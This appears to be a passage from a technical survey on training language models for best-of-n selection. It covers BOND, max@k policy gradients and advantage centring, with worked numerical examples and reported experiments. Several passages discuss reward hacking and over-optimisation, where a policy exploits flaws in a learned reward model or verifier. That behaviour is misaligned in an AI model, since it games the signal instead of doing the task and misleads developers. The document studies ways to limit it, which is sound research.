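Fine-tuning on winners raises the log-probability of the output that best-of-n selects. No reward multiplies the score in this update, so with ordinary draws from the policy the expected update would be zero. The winners come from a different distribution, $\pi^{(n)}$. Let $w(y) = \pi^{(n)}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ be the factor by which selection changes an output's probability. These weights average to 1 under the policy, and the expected-score identity gives

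$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(n)}}[s_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[w\, s_\theta] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(w,\, s_\theta), \qquad w(y) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

The formula for $w$ holds for continuous ratings, where $F(y)$ is again the probability that a single draw is rated no higher than $y$. The first step of fine-tuning on winners is therefore a policy-gradient step with $w$ as the reward. The ratings affect this step only through their order.

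In the three-output example with $n = 2$, A, B and C win with probabilities 0.72, 0.09 and 0.19, so their weights are 1.2, 0.3 and 1.9. The expected score is each output's probability of winning minus its probability under the policy, which gives (0.12, −0.21, 0.09). Ordinary training on the ratings gives (0.12, −0.24, 0.12).

Lowering the temperature also makes the expected score nonzero, but this score carries no information about the reward, because tempering reweights outputs by the policy's own probabilities. At $T = 0.5$ it was (0.183, −0.104, −0.078). If the reward model gave every output the same rating and the system broke ties at random, the best-of-n winners would be ordinary draws with an expected score of zero, while the tempered sampler's expected score would not change.

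The two effects add when a system selects winners from tempered candidates. Best-of-2 at $T = 0.5$ gives an expected score of (0.319, −0.262, −0.057), of which selection contributes (0.136, −0.157, 0.021) and tempering contributes the rest. C's logit therefore falls, even though the reward model rates C highest.

### What ranks keep and what they discard

Fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ winners depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs, and no output's weight can exceed $n$, so extreme ratings have a limited effect. If the reward model rated C at 2,000 instead of 2, the policy gradient for C's logit would rise from 0.12 to about 180, but C's weight in fine-tuning on winners would stay at 1.9.

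However, ranks also discard the size of small differences. For continuous ratings, the variance of the weights is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ whether the ratings differ by 6 or by 0.001. The standard deviation is therefore 0.58 for $n = 2$ and 2.7 for $n = 16$. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, selection turns a meaningless difference in ratings into a full-sized update.

Errors that cancel in the policy gradient can also stop cancelling when samples are ranked. In the policy with a single parameter, errors of −2 on B and +2 on C had zero covariance with the score, so they left the policy gradient unchanged at −0.3. If the system selects the best of two samples by true reward and breaks ties at random, the expected score of the winners is also −0.3. With the flawed ratings, it is −0.03, because B and C no longer tie and C now beats A. The errors cancelled in the gradient because it is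 linear in the reward, but selection depends on the reward nonlinearly.

### Distilling best-of-n into the policy

If all the winners come from the starting policy, fine-tuning stops changing the policy once it has learned the winner's distribution. An overrated output can then become at most $n$ times as likely as it was at the start. Repeated rounds that sample from the updated policy remove this limit. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that taking the best of $n$ draws from a best-of-$n$ distribution is the same as taking the best of $n^2$ draws from the original one, so $M$ rounds amount to best-of-$n^M$. In the example, four exact rounds of best-of-2 take the true reward from 0.60 to 0.72, then 0.65, 0.43 and 0.19.

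BOND, short for Best-of-N Distillation, combines fine-tuning on winners with a policy gradient that has the same target. For continuous ratings, $\log \pi^{(n)} = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \log n + (n-1)\log F$, so

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}) = (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log F(y)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log n$$

This is the usual penalised objective with $\log F$ as the reward and a penalty weight of $1/(n-1)$. Since $\log F$ is never above zero, the objective has a maximum even if the ratings are heavy-tailed. The logarithm penalises bad outputs far more than it rewards excellent ones. It rises from −4.6 at the first percentile to −0.69 at the median, but by only 0.01 from the 99th percentile to the top.

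The two methods can therefore take very different routes to the same distribution. With $n = 16$, fine-tuning on winners starts with an expected update of (−0.415, −0.300, 0.715), which lowers the logit of A, the only good output. The policy gradient towards the same target starts with (2.84, −3.64, 0.80), which mainly shifts probability from B to A. Both methods end with C at 81% probability.

Sessa and colleagues tested an equal mixture of the two on text summarisation, using a T5 model and a learned reward model. The mixture brought the policy close to the winner's distribution, as measured by the KL divergence in both directions. Fine-tuning on winners alone raised the ratings' ranks more slowly. Repeated rounds with $n = 2$ or 4 kept raising the reward after single rounds with $n$ up to 16 had levelled off.

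The paper's practical algorithm, J-BOND, draws one output from the policy and two from an anchor, a slowly updated average of past policies. It fine-tunes the policy on the better of the anchor's two outputs. The policy's output gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it is worse than both anchor outputs, and 0 otherwise. An output of median rank is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 0.5$, which equals $\log F$ at the median.

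Google used J-BOND for its Gemma 1.1 models. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty weights. This reward comes from the same reward model used in training, so the comparison cannot show over-optimisation. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that a reward based on ranks resists reward hacking better, but they do not test this.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use only the policy-gradient direction and likewise suggest that ranks may make training less sensitive to outliers. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. In comparisons of reward against KL divergence and of win rate against KL divergence, their method produced half of the points that no other fine-tuning method beat on both measures. Fine-tuning on winners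 alone gave a poor trade-off. But the classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so this task could not produce the extreme ratings whose influence ranks are meant to limit.

*InfAlign* (2024) comes closer to a test. It calibrates each rating against the reward model's ratings of the reference model's answers to the same prompt, then transforms the result to suit the selection procedure used at inference. Best-of-n distillation corresponds to one choice of transformation. The paper reports that calibration reduces reward hacking and improves the win rate. This supports judging answers relative to others for the same prompt, but calibration also removes differences in level and scale between prompts, so the benefit may not come from limiting extreme values.

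### The gradient of the expected maximum

If developers plan to draw $n$ outputs and keep the best, they can train the policy to raise the expected highest reward, $J_n = \mathbb{E}[\max_j r_j]$. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is the probability that at least one of $n$ answers is correct, called pass@k, where $k$ is the number of draws. The version for arbitrary rewards is max@k. Every output can affect the maximum, so the direct gradient multiplies the maximum by the sum of all $n$ scores.

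Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, reduce its noise with the expected-score identity. The best rating among the other $n-1$ outputs is independent of output $i$, so its product with that output's score averages to zero. Subtracting it leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\max_j r_j - \max_{j \neq i} r_j\big)\, s_\theta(y_i)\Big]$$

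The bracketed term is zero for every output except the highest-rated one, where it equals the gap between the best and second-best ratings. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) calls the average of this term over the other draws the expected improvement of an output.

The expected gradient again has the covariance form $\operatorname{Cov}(g_n, s_\theta)$, where $g_n(y)$ is $n$ times the expected improvement. Differentiating $g_n$ with respect to the output's rating gives

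$$\frac{dg_n}{dr} = n\,F(r)^{n-1}$$

This expression is also the winner's weight, which is the effective reward in fine-tuning on winners. Here it is the slope of the effective reward, so the size of the rating matters again, especially for the highest ratings. With $n = 16$, a small change in the highest rating counts 16 times as much as in ordinary training, and a small change at the median counts about 0.0005 times as much. Rating errors count for more than in ordinary training only above roughly the 83rd percentile.

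In the example, the gradient for $n = 2$ is (0, −0.18, 0.18), which raises C's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves the logit of A, the only good output, unchanged. At $n = 16$ the gradient is (−0.198, −0.099, 0.296), so A's logit falls too. When an output has the highest rating and a probability of $c$, a further increase in its rating affects its logit $n(1-c)^{n-1}$ times as much as in ordinary training. For an output that appears once in a thousand draws, the factor is 15.8 at $n = 16$. Training for the maximum therefore favours rare, highly rated outputs, for which the reward model's training data is likely to contain few comparisons.

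A KL penalty gives less protection there too. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the best penalised policy for max@k and finds that the penalty's effective strength varies with each output's reward. The derivative above explains the direction of this variation, because the optimal policy's log-probability rises with the rating at a rate of $nF^{n-1}/\beta$, which makes the penalty effectively $n$ times weaker at the top of the ratings.

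### Centring the new advantages

The expected improvement is never negative, so training makes even mediocre winners more likely. Its positive average adds noise and would also cause drift if the sampler and learner differed. Subtracting the average improvement of the other outputs does not work, because those improvements may have been measured against output $i$, which makes the baseline depend on $r_i$.

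Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, recompute the others' improvements with output $i$ removed from the comparisons. The resulting advantage is the average maximum of the groups of $k$ that contain the output minus that of the groups that don't, and it sums to zero in every batch. The earlier rewards of 5, 3 and 1 show how it works for $k = 2$:

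| Reward | Ordinary leave-one-out advantage | Expected improvement | Centred advantage for max@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

Training for the maximum treats second place the same as last place. Adding a constant to all three rewards changes none of the columns.

Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards and $k = 2$. By the end of training on Llama, centring had reduced the estimated variance of the gradient by 77.4% compared with an existing method that uses only the expected improvement. Averaged over five benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts was 2.4% higher on Llama and 5.2% higher on Qwen. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts. The researchers leave noisy rewards to future work.

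### Experiments on programming problems

With right-or-wrong rewards, the gap between the best and second-best answer is nonzero only if exactly one of the $k$ answers is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens with probability $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is highest at $p = 1/k$, so easy problems contribute almost nothing. When Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, training for the best of four did only slightly better than ordinary training.

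In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used a graded but still verifiable reward, the share of unit tests that a program passes. To motivate a different objective, they first showed that ordinary GRPO raised the proportion of CodeContests problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the proportion solved within 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%.

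They then trained the same model for max@k on 2,490 problems, sampling eight programs per problem and making several updates on each batch. Because the maximum depends jointly on $k$ outputs, the exact correction for stale samples is a product of $k$ importance ratios. They approximated this product by one plus the sum of the ratios' deviations from one, which is accurate only while all the ratios are close to one. The table shows the average share of tests passed by the best of 128 programs.

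| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
| Best minus second-best | 0.678 | 0.557 | 0.235 | 0.230 | 0.546 |
| Expected improvement | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.484 |
| Centred and divided by standard deviation | 0.693 | 0.579 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.673 |
| With correction for stale samples | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

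The new method was significantly better than the next best one on every dataset except LiveBench. It improved only slightly on the untrained model on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, although the average for a single program rose from 0.317 to 0.370 on CodeContests and from 0.266 to 0.338 on LiveCodeBench. Using the expected improvement alone made the best of 128 worse on all five datasets, even though it is an unbiased estimate for fresh samples. The centred version did better on every dataset, which fits Takashiro and colleagues' argument, but it also divided by the standard deviation.

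A program that passes every unit test is usually correct, so the highest unit-test scores contain few errors. Over-optimisation of a learned reward model appears at the highest scores, so these gains are weak evidence about the effects of training for the highest score that such a model will give.

### Training the policy to suit a flawed selector

A system can select with one reward and train on another. If the reward model picks the winner but training maximises the winner's true reward, the gradient changes completely:

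| $n$ | Maximise the winner's rating | Maximise the winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.120, −0.240, 0.120) | (0.240, −0.180, −0.060) |
| 2 | (0.000, −0.180, 0.180) | (0.216, −0.072, −0.144) |
| 4 | (−0.156, −0.110, 0.266) | (0.194, 0.065, −0.259) |
| 16 | (−0.198, −0.099, 0.296) | (0.198, 0.099, −0.296) |

In the right-hand column, the downward push on C's logit grows with $n$, because the reward model selects C over A whenever both appear. B is just as bad as C, but its logit rises when $n$ is 4 or more. The reward model always ranks B below A, so a B among the candidates does little harm. The policy therefore learns to avoid outputs that the reward model wrongly ranks above better ones.

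*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method of this kind. In its general form, a verifier selects one of the samples and a separate task reward determines the update, so the policy can tolerate the verifier's errors. The researchers trained Gemma 2B on the MATH dataset, using a learned verifier to choose among 32 answers both in training and at test time. The accuracy of the chosen answer rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and that of a single answer from 22% to 26%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's ratings did poorly, which they attribute to reward hacking.

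Versions that used the correct answers for selection during training improved less when the learned verifier chose the answer at test time. They did raise pass@32, the rate at which at least one of 32 answers is correct, from 60.0% to 67.0%, whereas training with the learned verifier hardly changed it. The policy had apparently adapted to the selector it trained with. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, where unit tests supplied the reward, training for the best of several answers raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

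This remedy needs a trustworthy reward during training, even if only the flawed one is available afterwards. Known answers provide it for mathematics, but for open-ended questions developers would need people or a stronger model to judge the winners. If the same reward model both selects and judges, training goes back to maximising the winner's rating.
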